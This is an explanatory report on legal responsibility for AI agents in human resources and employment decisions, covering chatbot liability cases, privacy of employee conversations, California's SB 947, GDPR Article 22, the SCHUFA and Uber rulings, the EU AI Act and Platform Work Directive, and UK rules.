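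In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

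The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and employment law has its own rules on promises about pay and benefits. But the reasoning applies fairly well to HR agents. An employee who turned down other work because an agent promised her 16 weeks of paid leave would have to show that she reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result. If her employer had shut down the HR phone line, it would struggle to argue that she should have called to check.

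She would also need proof of what the agent told her. Moffatt had a screenshot. An employer should let employees download their conversations, and should keep the version of the policy that the agent used.

A chatbot's wrong advice can harm people who never saw it. In March 2024, The Markup, a news organisation, found that New York City's chatbot for business owners had wrongly told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips. An employer who followed this advice would have broken the law, and the workers would have lost the money. The city added warnings but kept the chatbot online. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down.

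The same thing can happen inside a company because managers ask HR agents about their staff. If a manager asks whether he can refuse an employee's leave and the agent wrongly says yes, the employee hears only the refusal. The agent should therefore refer managers to a person before they refuse leave or an accommodation. The refusal should include the rule and someone the employee can contact if she disagrees.

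### What employees tell the agent, and who can read it

An employee may tell an HR agent that she is pregnant, depressed or afraid of her manager, and people can read at least some of what employees tell AskHR. According to HRM Asia, LaMoreaux's team learned from conversations that employees had marked with a "thumbs down", and junior HR staff contact people who report a bad experience. IBM's *The CHRO's guide to AI in HR* recommends a monitoring tool that alerts the employer when an AI gives unexpected answers.

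An employer needs some of this access to check the conversations for wrong advice. It can limit the harm by removing names and having auditors outside the employee's chain of command do the reading. Removing names doesn't always hide who wrote a message, though, because a detail such as "I'm due in May" can identify someone in a team of eight.

In the United States, employers can generally read messages on their own systems. But federal disability law requires them to keep medical information they obtain through their questions or examinations confidential and separate from the ordinary personnel file, though they may tell supervisors about the changes an employee needs at work. European data protection law goes further by requiring a legal basis for using personal data, limiting its use for new purposes, and letting employees ask for a copy.

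Laws against retaliation protect an employee who reports harassment or asks for an accommodation, but they don't cover everything she might type. She might ask, for example, how much notice she must give if she leaves in March. An HR adviser might remember the question, but a company with a searchable log could list everyone who asked it that year and pass them over for promotion. Few American laws would forbid that, and the employees would have trouble finding out.

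An agent could also reveal personal information that it has stored. If an employee says she is pregnant when she asks about leave, the agent could disclose this later when her manager asks who is available for a summer project. *CAGE-1* includes a check that an HR agent avoids storing personal information unnecessarily. The HR system should also let the agent retrieve only the records that the person asking is allowed to see.

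Before an employee types anything, the agent should tell her who can read the conversation and how long the company keeps it. This notice won't help someone who needs information but doesn't want her employer to know she asked. For her, the company can publish its policies on a page that doesn't record who reads them, and let employees ask general questions without logging in. An employee could then look up her notice period or the procedure for reporting harassment before deciding whether to tell anyone.

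## Laws that require a human decision: California's SB 947 and European rules

IBM chooses to have people handle misconduct and low performance. From 1 July 2027, California will require employers to involve a person whenever software plays a large part in disciplining or dismissing an employee. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. Its supporters call it the No Robo Bosses Act.

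### What SB 947 requires

The law applies to any "automated decision system". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) defines this as a process based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation, and that assists or replaces a human decision with a material effect on people. The definition excludes calculators, databases and spam filters, but covers many tools much simpler than an agent. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which 90% of American managers said they had at least one tool for automated management.

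An employer's duties depend on how heavily it relies on the system. It may not discipline or dismiss anyone based solely on the system's output. If it relies "primarily" on the output, it must have a person corroborate the decision using the data behind the output or other information, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for that decision, although it could still dismiss the employee on other evidence.

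An employer that relied primarily on a system must also give the employee a separate written notice when it tells her of the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on the system, that a person corroborated the output, whom she can contact, and that the employer may not retaliate against her for using her rights. She can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her data that the system used.

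These duties depend on the word "primarily", which the law doesn't define, as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out. The employer is the first to judge whether the word applies. If it decides the software was only one factor among several, it sends no notice, and the employee may never learn that software was involved.

A sensible test would be whether the employer would have made the same decision without the software's output. If a supervisor had complained about a worker for months before the software flagged him, the employer can probably show that it would have acted anyway. If nobody had noticed a problem until the software flagged him, the employer relied primarily on the software, whatever reason the dismissal letter gives.

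### One dismissal under the law

Suppose a warehouse uses software that recommends dismissing anyone with eight or more absences in 90 days. It flags a woman with nine. Six of these were days of protected family leave, which she spent caring for her seriously ill father, but the time clock records only that she was absent. On Monday morning a manager receives her name with 11 others and approves all 12 dismissals in a minute. (The case is invented, but National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives a similar example of software that mistakes protected leave for chronic absence.)

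Because the manager approved the dismissals, the employer might argue that it did not rely solely on the software. But it still relied primarily on the software, and the manager spent five seconds on each name, too little time to corroborate anything. The employer would have complied if the law required only that a person approve each dismissal.

Suppose the manager opens the time-clock records and counts nine absences. The law lets a reviewer use the same data as the system, so the employer could argue that she has corroborated the output. But nobody disputed the number of absences. The mistake was to treat six days of protected leave as a reason for dismissal, which the manager can discover only by opening the leave file. There she would find that only three absences count, fewer than eight, and the employer could no longer use the recommendation.

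An earlier version of the bill, from June 2026, would have dealt with this better because it required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026). The final text lets the employer choose between the system's data and other evidence, and a reviewer in a hurry will choose the data already on her screen. Reviewers who see only that data tend to repeat the system's mistakes. Other rules would still protect the woman in this example, because SB 947 forbids employers to use a system to violate employment law, and dismissing someone for taking protected leave is already illegal. An employee whom the software marked down for slow work on a broken machine would have no such protection.

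The notice gives the employer another reason to do the review properly. If the manager only clicked "approve", a notice stating that a person corroborated the output would be false, and the system's log of 12 approvals in a minute would help to prove it. The notice would also help the woman if it describes her data, because she can see immediately what went wrong if it lists nine absences with their dates.

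By then she has lost her job, and SB 947 doesn't give her a right of appeal. The contact person has to give her information but doesn't have to reconsider the decision. She can complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, who may investigate and order temporary relief, or a public prosecutor can sue. She can't sue under this law herself because the legislature removed that provision before passing the bill, as the Business Software Alliance (2026) noted in a letter opposing it.

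### Penalties and the burden of proof

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose a proper review takes an hour and costs $60, and an employer that skips it has a 5% chance of paying the penalty. The expected penalty is $25, which alone would not justify the review. In a lawsuit, the state can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which could make reviews worthwhile for a large employer with many dismissals.

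The law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the person bringing a case shows that the employer used a system to make the decision. The employer must then prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it met the law's requirements. This is reasonable, since the employer has the records. But the clause seems to contain a drafting mistake. Its condition refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the law elsewhere calls dismissals "termination", so an employer could argue that the burden does not shift when it dismisses someone. A court may well reject that reading, because the same sentence later mentions termination.

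The law covers public and private employers of any size. It exempts some aerospace and defence work. It also exempts employees whose union agreement explicitly waives the law and protects them from "algorithmic management" in some other way.

### How SB 947 differs from the bill Newsom vetoed

In October 2025 Newsom vetoed an earlier bill by the same senator, Jerry McNerney. That bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), covered more people and more decisions than SB 947.

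| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees, independent contractors and, for notices, job applicants | Employees |
| Notice before use | At least 30 days for pay, scheduling, promotion and most other decisions | None |
| Job applicants | The employer tells them that it uses a system in hiring | None |
| Review of dismissals | A person reviews the output and any other relevant information | A person corroborates the output from its data or other information |
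| If the reviewer finds the output wrong | No explicit rule | The employer may not use it |
| Employee's data | A copy of the last 12 months | A description |
| Customer ratings | Not as the only or main input | Allowed |

For hiring, SB 7 required only a notice to applicants. It required human review only for discipline, dismissal and deactivation (cutting off a contractor's access to work), so an employer could still have let software reject job applicants without a person reviewing them. SB 947 is narrower in most respects but stricter about what happens when a reviewer disagrees with the software.

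In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, Newsom agreed that unregulated systems can harm workers. But he objected that SB 7 would have required businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" to give notice. An employer using software that suggests who should work on Saturday could have had to notify the whole staff. He also wanted to see first how well the state's new privacy regulations worked, according to *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025).

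His objection to the notices is fair, because people who get a notice about every tool soon stop reading them. The objection is weaker for job applicants. SB 7 would have let employers notify them with one line in the advertisement or in an automatic reply, and an applicant who doesn't know that software screened her has no reason to question the result.

### The unions' case and the employers' case

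The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored SB 947, begins its case with mistakes that software makes because it lacks context. The Assembly committee's analysis describes a company whose cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, and some drivers lost bonuses. Someone who watched the video would have seen what happened. This is a good argument for requiring evidence, since a supervisor who saw only the score would have had no reason to object.

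The unions and their allies also told the committee that 60% of managers use AI for decisions such as raises and dismissals, and that 20% of those let it decide without human input. That would be about 12% of all managers. The figures come from ResumeBuilder, a company that sells help with job applications, so they are weak evidence of how often software dismisses people by itself. When Newsom signed the bill, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) described its aim more broadly as "human control over this technology".

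Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed both bills. CalChamber (2025) thanked Newsom for stopping SB 7's "sweeping approach". The coalition then told the committee that SB 947 would also burden employers of every size, lead to expensive lawsuits and discourage companies from developing tools that could reduce bias. Its members said they shared the concern about dismissals based solely on software. The legislature later removed gig workers and private lawsuits from the bill, which addressed some of these objections.

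The Business Software Alliance, which represents companies that sell these systems, including Workday, IBM and OpenAI, points out that California already has privacy regulations on automated decisions and anti-discrimination rules on the same tools, and that each set defines the technology and the human role differently. A single dismissal could fall under several sets of rules. The employer would then have to work out whether a person was "involved" under one set and whether it relied "primarily" on the software under another.

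The complaint about overlap is sound, and the privacy regulations define a good reviewer better than SB 947 does. Under the regulations, according to the Business Software Alliance, a person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. SB 947 doesn't mention a reviewer's knowledge or authority. But the regulations' main duties apply only when nobody meets that standard, and they don't cover public employers. The state could have used the regulations' definition in SB 947, so that employers had only one test to learn and employees got a better review.

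Those regulations matter even more for hiring, because SB 947 doesn't cover it. From 1 January 2027, a covered business that uses software to reject applicants without human involvement must tell applicants beforehand and generally let them opt out or appeal to a person who can change the result. If software ranks 5,000 applications and recruiters read only the top 100, arguably no person was involved in rejecting the other 4,900. If the state's privacy agency reads its rules that way, the business must give those 4,900 applicants notice and a way to object.

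### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's introduction gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

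An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Consent is rarely a safe basis in employment, because an applicant who wants the job can hardly refuse.

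The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having software produce a score and someone else act on it. The EU's Court of Justice considered this arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to explain her score, and it told her only in general terms how it calculated scores. It argued that it merely supplied information, while lenders made the decisions.

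In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low enough score led to a refusal in almost every instance. The Court of Justice was concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

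Workday makes a similar argument in the United States, saying that it is a vendor and made none of the decisions. In Europe, a vendor whose "low" score nearly always led to rejection might be making automated decisions itself. It would then need to qualify for one of the three exceptions and give applicants meaningful information about how the scoring worked. The ruling concerned credit, and courts have not yet settled how far it applies to hiring.

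An employer could estimate how heavily its recruiters rely on a score by counting how many low-scoring applicants they invite to interviews. If the software gives 3,000 applicants a low score and recruiters invite only 6 of them, the score decided the result for nearly everyone. Inviting 300 would show that recruiters also use other information. A very low number might only mean that the scores were accurate, but that would not help the employer under the ruling, because the court asked how much the lender depended on the score, not whether the score was right.

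"Draws strongly" is close to California's "primarily relies", and neither phrase sets a numerical threshold. A Californian employer that relies primarily on software must add a corroborating reviewer, whereas in Europe strong reliance can make the scoring itself unlawful unless an exception applies.

### Uber's reviewers in Amsterdam

A court also has to decide whether the reviewer a company presents as the decision-maker really made the decision. Uber accused several drivers in Britain and Portugal of fraud and closed their accounts. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its international headquarters, and argued that software had dismissed them. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious activity, which a specialist team of employees then investigated.

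In 2021 the district court accepted Uber's statement that two employees had to agree before the company closed an account. As Uber described it, this rule is stronger than the single approval that most systems require.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that the human involvement had been little more than a symbolic act. Uber had not shown the reviewers' qualifications or what they had examined in these cases, and the reviewers had not heard the drivers' side before deciding. The court treated the decisions as automated under Article 22 and ordered Uber to explain them. In October 2023 a lower court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to do so.

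The two courts applied the same article to the same procedure. The first considered the steps in Uber's process, while the second wanted evidence of what people had done at each step. Two reviewers who see the same flag and the same trip data may agree every time without either learning anything new. A phone call to the driver might have produced an innocent explanation, such as a faulty phone causing an unusual pattern of cancelled trips.

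An employer that expects a court to ask such questions should log what the reviewer opened and what she found that the software didn't have. This would also help a Californian employer prove that someone corroborated a dismissal. The system has to create the record automatically, because reviewers who fill in a form afterwards will probably tick every box.

### The EU AI Act: oversight of systems, not approval of each decision

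The GDPR gives rights to people affected by a decision. The EU AI Act of 2024 mainly sets requirements for AI systems, and it lists the uses it treats as high-risk. In employment, these include placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. They also include deciding on promotion, dismissal and working conditions, monitoring performance, and allocating tasks based on someone's behaviour or personal traits.

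A tool that performs only a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into one format, can fall outside the high-risk rules, but those rules always cover tools that profile people. Profiling broadly means using personal data to evaluate someone, which most screening tools do.

Vendors will have to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice faults, override an output and stop the system. The Act also explicitly requires that these people can remain aware of automation bias. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, and tell applicants when they use one to help make decisions about them. An employer that breaks these rules could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover,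 far more than California's $500 penalty.

The Act doesn't require a person to approve each rejection or dismissal. An employer could comply with its oversight rules by having trained staff review difficult cases, audit samples and stop the system when results go wrong. The lack of a case-by-case approval requirement may be a strength, since the evidence suggests that reviewers who sign off on every case catch few errors. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies, so an employer that wants to automate individual rejections also needs to qualify for one of that article's three exceptions.

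These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment and the other listed uses. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed to follow were not ready, and without those standards vendors can't easily prove that their systems comply. But employers are already using these systems, and the delay leaves applicants without the Act's main protections for another 16 months, relying instead on the GDPR and discrimination law.

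### Platform workers and a deadline in December 2026

The EU has gone further for people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two more weeks or, if that is impossible, compensate the worker.

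Suppose a courier earns €600 a week, and a platform suspends him because its software flags his account as shared. He asks for a review that day and sends proof that he made the deliveries himself. If the platform takes the full two weeks to reply, he will have lost €1,200 by then, and the platform could take two more weeks to restore his account. The deadline is useful, but two weeks is a long wait for someone who pays rent each month. If a Californian company dismissed a warehouse employee by mistake, the employee would have no such deadline.

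The directive also addresses two weaknesses in human review that California's law does not. Platforms must protect the people who oversee the software from dismissal or discipline for overriding it. They must also evaluate how automated decisions affect workers at least every two years. If they find a high risk of discrimination, or find that the system's decisions have infringed workers' rights, they must change the system or stop using it.

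Platforms don't have to follow the directive until member states turn it into national law, which they must do by 2 December 2026. It is unclear how many of the 27 are on time. Counting notifications to the European Commission would not settle this, because a notified law may cover only some of the directive's duties. The Commission can take late governments to court, but that takes years. Until a courier's country passes the necessary law, she generally can't enforce the directive against the private platform she works for and has to rely on the GDPR, as the Uber drivers did.

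### The UK: automate first, let people object

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. British organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions to make most significant decisions by software alone. They need an ordinary legal basis for using the data, and they must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so an employer can't avoid these duties just by having someone click "approve".

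If a British employer's software rejects 550 applicants, as in the bookkeeping example, and 5% of them object, the employer has to reread only about 28 applications, so it can read them carefully. But if the software was wrong about 30 of the 550, and those 30 object no more often than the others, only one or two of them will get a second look. Even if they are four times as likely to object, 24 of them won't get one. An objection may also come too late, since the Act doesn't require an employer to keep the job open while it reconsiders.

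Britain and the EU differ less in hiring than they first appear to. European data protection authorities have accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automated screening to draw up a shortlist. That screening would fall under the contract exception, and applicants would have much the same rights to object as in Britain. An employer with 600 applications would find it harder to argue that its staff could not have read them all.

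### Why the laws cover hiring but not purchasing

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes employment, education, credit, policing and several other fields, but not ordinary corporate purchasing. SB 947 and the Platform Work Directive also protect only people who work. An agent that ranks applicants for a company's bookkeeping job is a high-risk system under the AI Act, but the same agent isn't if it ranks outside bookkeeping firms instead.

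The boundary is harder to draw when a supplier is self-employed. The Act's heading on employment includes "access to self-employment", and its rule on recruitment covers the "selection of natural persons", so an agent that chooses among individual freelancers may well be high-risk. Freelancers can also invoke the GDPR, which protects people but not companies. A freelancer who set up a limited company and did the same work for the same clients could lose much of this protection.

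The law is still justified in treating most purchases differently from hiring, because buyers usually see and pay for their own mistakes, while employers usually don't. Requiring human oversight of every routine order, such as printer paper, would be expensive and protect very few people.

The case is weaker for a small supplier that depends on one customer. The owner of the cart-repair firm in the earlier example might lose most of her income if Walmart's software ended her contract, which would be much like losing a job. In 2019 the EU recognised a similar dependence when it required online marketplaces to give sellers reasons for suspending them. A comparable rule could require large buyers to give a dependent supplier reasons and a person to contact before ending a contract, without classifying every purchasing agent as a high-risk system.

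Legal protection is weakest when the people who need the goods are neither the buyer nor the supplier. European procurement law protects losing bidders but gives no rights to a hospital patient who depends on a ceiling lift. To protect such patients, a legislature could require an agency to get written confirmation from someone on the ward that the ward can do without a service before software's recommendation to cancel it takes effect. That duty would depend on who would be hurt if the service stopped, so it would apply to a $35,000 maintenance contract but not to a $2 million order for office furniture.
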